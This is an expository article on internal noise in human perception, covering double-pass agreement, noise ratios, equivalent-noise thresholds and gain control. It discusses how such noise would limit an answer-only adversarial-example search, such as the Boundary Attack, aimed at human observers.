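# Internal noise in human observers and what it costs an iterative optimizer

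## Searching for misleading stimuli when the observer's answers vary

Internal noise is the variation in an observer's answers that comes from the observer rather than the stimulus. If a person looks at the same picture many times and presses one of two buttons each time, their answers will often differ. Peter Neri (2010), in *How inherently noisy is human sensory processing?*, used this disagreement to estimate how much noise the brain contributes. According to Neri's web page *Intrinsic noise*, when people see a stimulus near the limit of what they can detect a second time, they change their answer on about one trial in four.

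Psychologists study internal noise because it limits what people can see and hear. It also bears on a problem from computer science, where researchers have written programs that alter a picture little by little until an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, puts it in the wrong one. Such a program is an optimizer, a procedure that changes a stimulus step by step, guided by the answers it receives. An optimizer working on a person would have to rely on answers that vary from one showing of the same stimulus to the next. How much this would hinder the optimizer depends partly on how large the noise is and partly on where in the observer it arises.

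### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that an optimizer has altered until a classifier mislabels it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) gives the definition used in machine learning. If a classifier labels an image i correctly, an adversarial example is an image i + δ that it labels differently, where the size of the change δ stays within a small bound ε. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses the new label beforehand. In the paper's example, changing each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range made ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, label it a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the change.

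Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, clarify what counts as an adversarial example when the observer is a person. The example must cause a mistake, but a mistake cannot be defined as a departure from human judgment, because then no example could fool a human. They therefore treat the label that people give to the unaltered image as correct, and assume that a small change to the image leaves that label correct. The change does not have to be invisible, since a change that alters what a person reports has presumably altered what the person sees.

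Nobody knows whether people have adversarial examples in the strict sense. Wichmann and Geirhos think it extremely unlikely. They conjecture that no 1% change to a picture of bananas will make a person call it a crocodile, because people recognize objects largely by shape and such a small change leaves the shape intact. But they also concede that the usual search methods do not carry over to human perception, which is "stochastic, sequence dependent and does not provide gradients". The lack of known examples may therefore mean that people do not have this weakness, or that the searches that expose it in machines are too hard to run on people.

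### What an optimizer can observe

In searches of this kind, the optimizer repeatedly proposes a change, observes the response and updates the stimulus. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced a simple example, the Boundary Attack. It starts with an image that already gets the label the attacker wants from the classifier, however little that image resembles the original. In each round, the optimizer proposes a random sideways move followed by a small move towards the original. It keeps the new image if the classifier still gives the wanted label, and otherwise goes back to the old one. It also adjusts its step sizes according to how often the sideways moves keep the wanted label. If about half of them do, the border between the two labels is roughly flat at that scale and the step is a reasonable size. If far fewer do, the optimizer takes smaller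 steps. Over many rounds, the image moves along the border until it can get no closer to the original.

A query is one presentation of one stimulus that returns one answer. How useful a query is depends on what it returns, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses this to classify attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

With full access to a network, the optimizer can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stimulus changes the response most. This single calculation shows how to adjust every pixel.

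With access to scores, the optimizer can use the classifier's confidence in each label but not its internals. It can still estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the image, measuring how each one changes the confidence in "cat" (from 0.83 to 0.82, say), and combining these differences.

An optimizer with access only to answers sees just the label, so most small changes have no visible effect until the image crosses the border between labels. Brendel and colleagues showed that such a search can still end with a good result. On VGG-19, a network for recognizing photographs, their Boundary Attack ended with a median squared change per pixel of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while two attacks that follow gradients ended at 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. But even without noise, attacks that use only answers can need many more queries. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) puts gradient attacks at roughly 1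 to 50 steps per image and says that attacks on answers alone can take orders of magnitude more.

A human observer normally gives only answers, and no instrument can measure the gradient of a person's judgment with respect to the pixels of a picture. An experimenter can ask for confidence ratings, but these come from the same noisy observer. Attacks that use only answers are therefore the natural model for a search on people. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) remark in *PopSkipJump* that such attacks apply to anything that can be queried enough times, "in principle, even humans". But most of these attacks assume that the same image always gets the same label.

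One way to avoid this difficulty is to search without using human answers. The optimizer works on artificial networks, whose gradients it can compute, and the experimenter shows people only the finished images. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used this method with networks trained to resist small changes. When the change to the image had a Euclidean length of 30 in pixel space, about 90% of people's category reports no longer matched the starting image. Internal noise makes such effects harder to measure afterwards, but it does not misdirect the search, because the search does not use people's answers.

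### A model of the noisy observer

A simple model makes the obstacle precise. The observer looks at a stimulus x and computes a number g(x), which is positive if the evidence favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". Internal noise then adds a random amount, fresh at each showing, from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s_int. The sum is the decision variable, the single internal quantity on which the answer depends. The observer answers "yes" if it exceeds zero. The noise has to be larger than −g(x) for that to happen, so

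P("yes") = Φ(g(x) / s_int),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. This is a simple case of signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions under noise, which *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) summarizes as the comparison of a noisy measurement with a threshold.

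If a person judges a blurred image to be "cat" on 60% of showings, the evidence for "cat", g(x), is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise, s_int, because Φ(0.253) is 0.60. Without noise, the person would answer "cat" every time. For a sharper image with g(x) at twice s_int, they would answer "cat" on about 98% of showings. These percentages depend only on the ratio of g(x) to s_int, so an observer with double the evidence and double the noise would give the same pattern of answers.

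Suppose an optimizer is being used to make the person stop saying "cat", and it finds a change that lowers g(x) by a tenth of s_int. The rate of "cat" answers falls from 60% to 56%. If the optimizer shows each version once and compares the two answers, its feedback is only slightly better than a coin toss. The answers are the same in 51% of cases, which gives no information about the change. They differ in the direction that favours the change in 26% of cases. In 22% they differ in the other direction, and the optimizer discards an improvement.

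Variable answers cause the most trouble near the border, where an answer-only search operates. Far from the border, answers are reliable but uninformative, because small changes do not alter them. Close to the border, small changes do alter the answers, but g(x) is near zero, so the answers are close to random. The Boundary Attack spends nearly all its queries in this region.

We can also use the model to define a mistake when the observer is inconsistent. A person who says "cat" on 60% of showings of a cat will misname it on the other 40%, even without an optimizer. A sensible criterion is therefore the majority answer, which is wrong only when g(x) has the wrong sign. By this standard, the blurred cat is an intermediate point in a search, not an adversarial example. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that ambiguous images in general are not convincing adversarial examples, because a convincing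 one starts from an image that the observer classifies correctly. They add that it should be possible to make one from an arbitrary image, whereas ambiguous pictures are special cases.

### Tasks and measures

Strictly speaking, each trial of a two-alternative forced-choice task presents two stimuli, and the observer must say which one contains the signal, without the option of answering "I don't know". Many authors use the term more loosely. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) counts any choice between predefined responses as forced choice, even if the trial shows a single stimulus. Elsayed and colleagues also followed the looser usage. Their subjects saw one image for 63 or 71 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The observer model above describes this single-image form.

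*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) reports an experiment of the same form that is close to the blurred cat example. The experimenters generated 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit, showed them one at a time for half a second, and asked participants to choose one of the two labels each time. Each participant completed 300 trials, which works out to one showing per picture. If 60% of participants call a picture a rabbit, there may be noise within each person's answers, or 60% may always say "rabbit" and the rest never. Distinguishing these explanations requires showing the picture to the same person repeatedly.

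Raw percentages also mix sensitivity with bias. Someone who tends to answer "cat" will be right about most cats and wrong about most dogs. d′ ("d-prime") removes the effect of bias. *Collinear features impair visual detection by rats* (2011) defines it as the distance between the means of two distributions in units of their common standard deviation. In the observer model, with internal noise alone, the d′ for two stimuli is the difference between their values of g, divided by s_int. If the blurred cat is paired with an image that the same person judges "cat" on 40% of showings, d′ is about 0.51. With one image per trial, the person sorts them correctly 60% of the time. With both images on the screen, the person can compare the two decision variables. Their difference has a standard deviation of √2 times s_int, so the person picks the right image with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 64%.

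The psychometric function describes how performance changes as the stimulus gets stronger, for instance as an experimenter gradually removes the blur. *Learning to Observe* (2019) writes it as

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ) f(x),

where f is an S-shaped curve with a location and a slope, and γ is the rate at which an observer succeeds by guessing. With two alternatives γ is usually one half. The threshold is the stimulus strength at which the curve reaches a chosen level of performance. *Modelling stochastic resonance in humans* (2017) names 75% correct and a d′ of 1 as the common choices. In the strict two-stimulus task they nearly coincide, since 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. Internal noise flattens the curve. If g grows in proportion to the strength of the signal, an observer with twice the noise needs twice the signal to reach threshold.

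Psychologists already use optimizers in experiments on people. *Learning to Observe* cites adaptive procedures such as QUEST as common practice. These procedures reduce the number of trials needed by choosing each new stimulus where the threshold most probably lies, and they work well enough when answers are inconsistent. But they search along a single dimension, such as contrast or blur, whereas an image has tens of thousands of pixels.

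The observer model omits lapses, in which people occasionally press the wrong button even when the signal is strong. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) allows for them with a ceiling on the psychometric function slightly below 100%. The noise may also not be Gaussian. *Intrinsic noise* reports that a Laplacian distribution fits Neri's measurements better. It has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so large disturbances are more frequent than the model predicts. For an optimizer, the riskiest assumption is probably that the noise is fresh at each showing. If answers depend on what came before, as Wichmann and Geirhos say they do, ten showings in a row provide less information than ten independent ones.

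### What the evidence has to settle

An optimizer can work around the noise by showing the blurred cat and its altered version many times each and comparing how often the observer gives each answer. Whether this takes ten showings or ten thousand depends on s_int, on how much each change moves g(x), and on how well the optimizer distributes its queries. A modest number would only slow the search, but no volunteer would complete millions of showings, so noise that required that many would protect people in practice, whatever their underlying weaknesses.

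In the observer model, noise can hide a weakness but cannot remove it. The noise enters after g(x), so it leaves the sign of g(x) unchanged, and with enough answers an optimizer could recover g(x)/s_int to any precision from the rate of "yes" answers. Noise that enters earlier may remove the weakness itself. Suppose that each showing jitters the image slightly before the observer evaluates it. The rate of "yes" answers then reflects many neighbouring images, and a narrow pocket of wrong answers around one image may average away, leaving no weakness for an optimizer to find, however many answers it collects.

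## Showing people the same stimulus twice

A double-pass experiment measures how often a person disagrees with themselves. The experimenter records a series of trials, runs the same series again and counts the answers that match. Green (1964) used the idea for hearing in *Consistency of auditory detection judgments*. Burgess and Colborne (1988) applied it to a simple visual task in *Visual signal detection* and showed how to convert the count into an amount of noise.

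Typically, each trial presents two patches of random grain, and the observer picks the one that also contains a signal, such as a faint bar. The grain is external noise, random variation that the experimenter adds to the stimulus, and the computer stores it so that the second pass can reproduce every trial exactly. Sometimes the grain resembles the signal and leads the observer to the wrong patch. Gold, Sekuler and Bennett (2004) explain in *Characterizing perceptual learning with external noise* that an observer without internal noise would give the same answers on both passes, including these mistakes. Any mismatch between the passes therefore comes from the observer's internal noise.

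The count would be misleading if people remembered their earlier answers. In Neri's 100-trial blocks, the last 50 trials repeated the first 50 in shuffled order, and the observers did not notice. Gold and colleagues replayed 400 trials in their original order, and their observers did not notice either. Random grain is hard to remember, but a photograph is easier. If an optimizer showed the same photograph several times in a row, the answers might agree partly because the person remembered their previous answer.

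### From two percentages to the noise ratio

Agreement alone does not show how much noise there is, because people agree with themselves more often on easy trials. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time in each of two sessions, and their answers are otherwise unrelated across sessions. Both answers to a trial are right in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of cases and wrong in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so the sessions agree 62.5% of the time even though the particular grain on each trial had no influence. Only agreement above this level shows that the grain affected the answers.

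Burgess and Colborne's method uses percent correct and percent agreement together. In its model, the observer reduces each patch to a single number, measured in units of the standard deviation that external noise gives it. This number averages zero for the patch without the signal and d_in for the patch with it. As before, internal noise adds a fresh Gaussian amount to each number. In these units, the standard deviation of that amount is k, the noise ratio (the standard deviation of the internal noise divided by that of the external noise). The decision variable is the difference between the two totals, and the observer is right when the patch with the signal has the larger total.

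As with any two images on the screen together, the observer picks the right one with probability Φ(d′/√2). Here d′ is d_in / √(1 + k²), so the proportion of correct answers is

P_c = Φ( d_in / √(2(1 + k²)) ).

Percent correct therefore fixes d′, but not d_in and k separately.

The second pass provides the missing information. The external noise is the same on both passes, while the internal noise is new, so the correlation between the two decision variables is

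r = 1 / (1 + k²).

To predict the agreement, let x stand for the effect of the external noise on one trial, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers that trial correctly with probability q(x) = Φ((d_in/√2 + x)/k) on each pass. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q(x)² + (1 − q(x))². Averaging over all trials, with φ as the Gaussian density, gives

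P_a = ∫ φ(x) [q(x)² + (1 − q(x))²] dx.

Jones, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Reduction of internal noise in auditory perceptual learning*, use the same equation for sounds, with the noise in hertz. A computer tries different values of d_in and k until the predicted P_c and P_a match the observed ones. Two measurements are enough to determine the two unknowns if the observer is unbiased, according to *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*.

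If there is no signal, the integral has a simple solution:

P_a = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With k = 0.75, r is 0.64 and the two passes agree on 72% of trials. With k = 1.35, r is 0.35 and agreement falls to about 61.5%. The table compares these values with the agreement that the full equation predicts for an observer who is right 75% of the time.

| Noise ratio k | Correlation r | Agreement, no signal | Agreement, 75% correct |
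|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 72.1% | 78.1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 61.5% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 63.3% |
| unlimited | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |

Suppose an observer is right on 75% of trials and gives the same answer to a repeated stimulus 74% of the time. The first figure gives a d′ of 0.95. The second gives a k of about 1, so internal and external noise are about equally large. Multiplying d′ by √(1 + k²) gives a d_in of 1.35, which means the observer would have been right on 83% of trials without internal noise.

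The estimate of k is much less certain than the percentages. With 300 pairs of trials, the standard error of the agreement is about 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to change an estimate of k from 1 to roughly 0.8 or 1.2. Large values are even harder to estimate, because agreement at k = 5 is less than one percentage point above the level for unlimited noise.

Bias can also distort the result, because someone who nearly always answers "no" will tend to give the same answer both times, whatever they see. Burgess and Colborne's equations assume that observers have no bias, and Ahumada later derived a version that allows for bias.

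### How large the noise is

Neri applied the method to 20 data sets from his own projects, with 40 participants in total. The tasks included hearing a burst of sound, judging moving dots, seeing depth from the two eyes' images and finding details in natural scenes. He adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about three times in four, except in a few conditions where he deliberately made the signal weaker or stronger. The average d′ was 0.97.

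Across 419 estimates, k averaged 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so internal noise usually influenced the decision more than the grain on the screen did. The estimates follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few large values pull up the mean. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates gives a k of about 1.2.

Neri excluded any estimate below 0.2 or above 5 as unreliable, which removed about 11% of the total. This seems to have lowered the mean, which rises to 1.8 when those estimates are restored. The excluded estimates were based on about 400 trials each, compared with 570 for the rest, so scarce data probably explains some of them. But it does not explain the high mean, because with all estimates included, the fifth with the fewest trials averaged about 1.7 and the fifth with the most about 1.9.

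Burgess and Colborne had found a k of only 0.75 ± 0.1. Lu and Dosher (1999) describe their result as an additional noise of about 0.6 to 0.8 times the external noise. Neri attributes the difference to the tasks. Burgess and Colborne used a simple detection task. The three comparable data sets in Neri's collection, which used static targets that differed from the background in brightness, gave 0.83, 0.8 and 0.9. His two sets with natural scenes averaged 1.4 and 1.3. He calculated about 1.1 from published data on face recognition.

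Neri is cautious about concluding from these figures that the noise grows with the complexity of the judgment. The highest average in his collection, 2.5, came from bars that observers saw in depth, which few researchers would call a high-level stimulus. The noise was also higher for sounds than for pictures, 1.7 against 1.3, although people were about equally sensitive to both. For an optimizer that alters photographs, the values for natural scenes are probably the most relevant.

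In the observer model, k determines how much a given change in the evidence affects the answers. Suppose an observer says "yes" to a picture half the times it is shown, and an optimizer finds a change that raises g(x) by one standard deviation of the external noise. The rate of "yes" answers then rises to 91% if k = 0.75, but only to 77% if k = 1.35.

Internal noise also limits how well anyone could predict a person's answers, even with a perfect model of how that person sees. The best prediction for each stimulus is the answer the person gives more often. If half the stimuli always get the same answer and the other half get random ones, the person agrees with themselves on 75% of trials, and the best predictions are also right 75% of the time. If every stimulus instead gets its usual answer with the same probability p, agreement is p² + (1 − p)², so 75% agreement means the best predictions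 are right about 85% of the time. For two alternatives, the highest possible prediction accuracy lies between the agreement rate P_a and (1 + √(2P_a − 1))/2. In Neri's data, this range is about 0.70 to 0.84.

Differences between people also matter, because an optimizer would have to work with particular observers. Reynoso, Freed and colleagues (2026) compared 21 schizophrenia patients with 21 healthy controls in a preliminary conference abstract, *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*. Each person saw 201 noisy striped patches twice in virtual reality and said which way the stripes leaned. The patients were less consistent (p = 0.02), but they were also less accurate, and lower accuracy reduces consistency even when the noise ratio is the same. After the researchers corrected for accuracy, the difference in internal noise was only marginal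 (p = 0.07). Data collection is still under way.

### Photographs, moving images and words

Grain is an artificial source of variation. Outside the laboratory, people make mistakes partly because two objects at the same distance, or moving at the same speed, can look very different. Some researchers therefore use this natural variation instead of external noise. They show people the same photographs or films twice and calculate how much of the variation in the decision variable repeats the second time.

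White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, repeated every trial of a depth-judgment task. They cut small patches from 98 stereo photographs of real-world scenes in which a laser had measured the distance at every pixel. Each trial showed two patches for a quarter of a second each, and the observer said whether the second looked nearer or farther than the first. Three observers, including both authors, each answered 5,000 different trials twice in each of two experiments.

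In one experiment, the patches kept their natural variation in depth. In the other, the experimenters removed it by showing both eyes the same image, which made each patch look flat. By comparing the two, they separated the effect of the surface's shape from the effect of its pattern of light and dark. Each had its own effect on performance, and together they accounted for a large proportion of the total variance.

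White and Burge found that patches with more variation in depth were harder to judge, but that answers to individual patches became more predictable. The noise ratio helps explain this. More variation in the stimuli increases the part of the decision variable that repeats on the second pass. If internal noise does not grow as much, k falls and agreement rises, even though people make more mistakes. The three observers also made similar mistakes. A patch that consistently misleads one person will therefore probably mislead others, which could let an optimizer combine answers from several people. But a study of three people judging depth in small patches is weak evidence that people also share errors when recognizing whole objects.

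People also make errors that are not random. Someone who ignores the top half of every picture will make the same avoidable mistakes each time. To separate such flaws from internal noise, researchers compare people with an ideal observer, a computer model that makes the best possible use of the information in the stimulus. Chin and Burge, in *Predicting the Partition of Behavioral Variability in Speed Perception with Naturalistic Stimuli*, built one for judging speed. Their three observers, again including both authors, watched pairs of quarter-second films in which strips of natural images drifted across a small window, and chose the faster one. One pass took 3,500 trials. The observers used the images in a close to ideal way, but did worse than the model, almost entirely because of internal noise.

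This result does not extend to every task. If an observer is otherwise ideal, internal noise reduces efficiency, the share of the available information that the observer uses, to 1/(1 + k²). Neri calculates that this is about 40% for a typical person. But when Gold and colleagues trained people to identify faces and textures, their efficiency was still only about 1 to 2% at the end. Even a k of 3 would reduce efficiency only to 10%, so most of the remaining loss must have been systematic. In the observer model, a systematic flaw is part of g(x) and recurs at every showing, so an optimizer could exploit it. People who judge speed well may therefore still have exploitable flaws in recognizing faces or objects.

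Internal noise also affects judgments of stimuli that are clear and shown for long enough to read. In *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012) studied people who decided whether strings of letters were real words. The letters were easy to see, and participants had time to read them. The strings varied in how much they resembled words. The data came from a Dutch project in which 39 people each judged more than 28,000 strings. Block 50 repeated the 500 strings of block 1, usually several weeks later and after more than 20,000 other decisions, so participants are unlikely to have remembered their first answers.

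The participants were slightly biased towards answering "non-word", so Diependaele and colleagues used Ahumada's equations and found a k of about 0.6. Even an ideal model could have predicted only 83 to 91% of the answers. Consistency was lowest, close to 50%, for words that occur fewer than 10 times per million, so a participant who accepted such a word in the first block was not much more likely than chance to accept it again.

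These experiments also test whether an optimizer could learn more from how quickly people answer, since a slow "yes" might mean that the person was close to saying "no". The response times were about three times as noisy as the choices, and only about 8% of their variance from trial to trial was consistent between the two blocks. Response times might still be useful as extra information, but an optimizer could learn little about the stimulus from a single one.

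### Whether practice reduces the noise

A long search would give its observer a lot of practice. If practice made people less noisy, the optimizer's feedback would improve during the search. Experiments on whether practice reduces noise appear to give conflicting results.

Gold and colleagues trained people to recognize ten unfamiliar faces or ten abstract textures under heavy visual noise. In their double-pass experiment, two people learned the faces and two learned the textures, over six sessions of 800 trials. Thresholds, here the signal energy needed for 50% correct answers, fell by as much as a factor of 14. The relation between accuracy and agreement across the two passes stayed nearly the same, which suggests that practice made people better at using the signal without much reducing their internal noise.

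Converted from ratios of variance to k, the estimates fell between the first and last sessions from 3.4 to 2.0 and from 4.3 to 3.0 for the two people who learned faces, and from 1.4 to 1.0 and from 1.7 to 1.4 for the two who learned textures. Gold and colleagues found no systematic decline across the sessions, but they accept that small reductions in noise may have contributed.

They also calculated how far the internal noise would have had to fall to explain all the improvement. For both people who learned textures, the variance of the noise would have had to become negative, which is impossible. The calculation also ruled out a fall in noise as the full explanation for one of the two people who learned faces. For the other, the difference between the required and measured reduction was not statistically significant.

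Jones and colleagues reached a different conclusion about hearing. Fifteen adults with no experience of such experiments heard two tones near 1,000 hertz and picked the higher one. The experimenters added external noise by shifting the pitch of each tone by a random amount. Over four daily sessions of 1,600 trials, average internal noise fell from 4.52 to 2.93 hertz. All four methods of analysis, including the double-pass method, showed a decline, while the other measures, such as attentiveness, did not consistently improve. Two highly experienced listeners had even less noise, about 0.7 and 1.1 hertz.

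Jones and colleagues trained a small artificial network on the same task, with 60 inputs that imitated nerve fibres tuned to different pitches. The network learned only by changing how much weight it gave to each input, yet all four methods gave lower estimates of internal noise after training. A lower estimate therefore does not show that a listener's nerves have become less noisy, since the listener may have learned to rely on the most useful ones.

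The choice of external noise may explain part of the disagreement. In the hearing experiment, the signal and the external noise were both changes in pitch. A listener who becomes twice as sensitive to pitch responds twice as strongly to both, so the same internal noise amounts to half as many hertz. In the visual experiment, the external noise was grain across the whole image. Someone who learns which features distinguish two faces may respond more strongly to the faces but not to the grain, in which case k stays the same. The same kind of learning could therefore look like less noise in one experiment and a stronger signal in the other.

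An optimizer could benefit from either kind of learning, because the same change to a stimulus would then shift people's answers more. But Gold and colleagues note that perceptual learning typically applies only to the stimuli and task that people practised, so a search that kept moving to new kinds of images might lose much of the advantage.

### Clearly visible images

A double-pass experiment could not confirm that internal noise is small for easy images such as a clear photograph of bananas, even though people rarely change their answers about them. If an observer names the photographs correctly on 99% of trials, two independent sets of answers would agree 98.02% of the time, compared with 100% for perfectly consistent answers. With 300 pairs of trials, unlimited noise would produce only about six more mismatches than no noise, and a few slips of the finger could produce as many. At 75%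 correct, the difference would be more than 110 mismatches.

White and Burge chose their stimuli with this problem in mind, aiming for conditions in which each answer occurred between 10% and 90% of the time. Clear images also lack the external noise against which the method measures internal noise. Spilioti, Vargesson and Neri encountered this in *Quantitative assessment of intrinsic noise for visually guided behaviour in zebrafish*, where fish chose between two animated shoals of different contrast. When the experimenters added no random variation in contrast, the fish repeated their choices about as often as percent correct alone would predict. The model predicts this however large the internal noise is, because without external variation no trials are consistently harder than others.

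A stable answer sets a lower limit on g(x)/s_int, the strength of the evidence relative to the noise. If someone calls a photograph "bananas" on all 300 independent showings, the true rate is probably above 99%, which would make g(x) at least 2.3 times s_int. But the ratio could be 3 or 30. We can't tell from these answers how far an optimizer would have to change the picture before they began to vary, or how large the noise would be at that point.

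Estimates of k from grainy images do not fill this gap. Neri found that k stayed about the same when he halved or doubled the signal strength, but this covers only a small range around the threshold. He also notes that the double-pass method mainly measures internal noise caused by visible external noise. As Spilioti and colleagues explain, if k stays constant while the external noise increases, the internal noise must increase in proportion. Extending this rule to an image with no grain would imply no internal noise.

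That is clearly wrong for at least some tasks. When Jones and colleagues removed the random shifts in pitch, their two experienced listeners' answers were almost as variable as before. Some internal noise therefore remains when the stimulus has no external noise, and measuring it requires another method, such as estimating equivalent noise from thresholds. But that estimate would be for a faint signal on a plain background. An optimizer that started from a clear photograph would produce a picture that is still clear but on the border between two categories, where the internal noise could be different.

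## Inferring internal noise from thresholds, and where it arises

Thresholds can be used to measure the internal noise that remains when a picture contains no grain. If internal noise already limits what an observer can detect, adding a little external noise makes almost no difference. The task becomes noticeably harder only when the external noise is about as large as the internal noise. Equivalent noise is the amount of external noise that would limit performance as much as the observer's internal noise does. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, treat it as irreducible noise that is always present in the stimulus.

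### Reading the noise off a curve

In a typical experiment, the observer looks for a faint pattern, such as a small patch of stripes, and the experimenter finds the threshold, which is the contrast at which the observer reliably detects the pattern. Contrast is how far the light and dark parts differ from the average brightness, as a percentage of that average. The experimenter then adds external noise at several levels and measures the threshold at each.

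The standard analysis, the linear amplifier model, assumes that the observer's response grows in proportion to contrast and that the internal noise is the same for every stimulus. Let σ_ext be the standard deviation of the external noise and σ_eq that of the equivalent noise, both in units of contrast. Their variances add, so a pattern of contrast c has a d′ of c/√(σ_ext² + σ_eq²). If the threshold is the contrast that gives a d′ of 1, then c² = σ_ext² + σ_eq². Real observers often need more contrast than this in strong noise, so the model divides by their efficiency, E:

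c² = (σ_ext² + σ_eq²) / E.

The energy of a pattern is proportional to c², so threshold energy is proportional to σ_ext² + σ_eq². A plot of c² against σ_ext² is a straight line with slope 1/E, and its height at zero external noise is σ_eq²/E. Dividing this height by the slope gives σ_eq².

Suppose an observer has these thresholds:

| External noise σ_ext (% contrast) | Threshold c (% contrast) | σ_ext² | c² |
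|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 7.84 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 16 | 31.36 |
| 8 | 10.3 | 64 | 106.09 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.56 and an intercept of 6.22. The equivalent noise is the square root of intercept over slope, or 2.0% contrast, and the efficiency is 1/1.56, or 64%. The thresholds roughly agree with this noise estimate. They barely change between 0 and 1% noise, but nearly double between 4% and 8%. The curve bends at about 2%, where the threshold has risen from 2.5% to 3.5%, a factor of √2. *Zero-dimensional noise* (Baker and Meese, 2012) uses this factor to define equivalent noise for a linear observer, because at that point the external noise has doubled the total variance.

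*Why Use Noise?* (Pelli and Farell, 1999) shows how to split an observer's sensitivity into efficiency and equivalent noise using just two thresholds, one with external noise and one without. This is enough if the model is right. For the observer in the table, the first and last rows alone give σ_eq² = 64 × 6.25/(106.09 − 6.25) = 4.0, almost the same as the full fit. The other rows are useful mainly for checking that the line is straight.

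The method is convenient because it needs only the proportion of correct answers and doesn't require repeating any stimulus exactly. But it assumes that the external noise only adds variation and that the response is proportional to contrast. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

### White noise also suppresses the signal

Most of these experiments use white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. The visual system contains many channels, each tuned to patterns of a particular size and orientation, and active channels suppress one another, a process called gain control. White noise activates many channels that do not respond to the target, and these may weaken the response of the channel that does.

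Baker and Meese passed white noise through filters that imitated the channels likely to detect their target, a small patch with a bright horizontal bar between two dark ones. The filters removed 92 to 98% of the noise contrast. Most of the noise therefore could not make the response to the target more variable, although it could still suppress that response.

Baker and Meese compared white noise, which adds grain to the display, with what they call zero-dimensional noise, or contrast jitter. For jitter, they added a random amount of the target pattern itself to both displays in each trial. The amount averaged zero, and negative amounts swapped the pattern's light and dark areas. Jitter acts directly on the channel that detects the target. They set both kinds of noise to raise the threshold about fourfold, which required eight times as much contrast for white noise as for jitter.

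Two observers, one of them Baker, then took part in four experiments. In one experiment, both displays of a trial had the same noise. If noise only adds variation, it should cancel when the observer compares the displays. With contrast jitter, thresholds fell by a factor of about 2.3 but stayed above the level without noise. With white noise, they fell by a factor of only 1.3.

In another experiment, the observers matched the contrast of a target in noise to that of a target without noise. White noise made the target look fainter, sometimes by more than half, while contrast jitter did not change its apparent contrast. Added variation would make the target look stronger on some trials and weaker on others, but not fainter on average.

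The observers also completed a double-pass experiment. With contrast jitter, their agreement was close to what the model predicts for a k between 0.25 and 0.5. With white noise, their agreement implied a k of about 1, although both kinds of noise had made the task equally hard. Some experiments with grain may therefore have produced high values of k because little of the grain reached the decision, not because the observer was especially noisy.

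The remaining experiment measured how steeply performance improved with contrast. Strong noise in the detecting channel should reduce this slope to that expected of a linear system. Contrast jitter roughly did this for both observers, but white noise did it fully for only one. Baker and Meese also compared their results with 17 earlier studies, most of which had found only a partial reduction. The experiment had only two observers, but the earlier studies make it less likely that they were unusual.

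If grain suppresses the signal as well as adding variation, the threshold line becomes too steep. The fit then tends to underestimate both efficiency and equivalent noise. Baker and Meese conclude that this puts most earlier conclusions about equivalent noise in question.

### A weaker response can look like more noise

Contrast jitter avoids suppression from other channels, but the response to the target may still not be proportional to its contrast. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, use a response function that many experiments support:

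f(c) = c^2.4 / (z + c²).

The response rises faster than contrast for faint patterns and more slowly for strong ones. The constant z sets the gain, so a larger z means a weaker response to faint patterns. An observer with internal noise σ detects a pattern when f(c) is about as large as σ. For a faint pattern, c² is small compared with z, so f(c) is roughly c^2.4/z and the threshold is roughly (zσ)^(1/2.4). Doubling z raises the threshold as much as doubling σ, so we cannot separate the two from a detection threshold.

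For a strong pattern, z hardly matters, because c² is much larger. Researchers can use this to separate noise from gain by adding a pedestal, a fixed amount of the pattern that appears in both displays. The observer then says which display has slightly more contrast. Noise should raise a person's thresholds on every pedestal, while low gain should raise them only on faint ones.

Baldwin and colleagues tested five experienced observers, including two of the authors, with coarse stripes (0.5 cycles per degree of visual angle) and fine stripes (6 cycles per degree). People need more contrast to see fine stripes, and earlier equivalent-noise studies had attributed this partly to greater internal noise. The pedestal results support a different explanation, because z increased 84-fold from coarse to fine stripes while internal noise increased only 1.4-fold. On the strongest pedestals, four of the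 five observers had about the same thresholds for both kinds of stripes.

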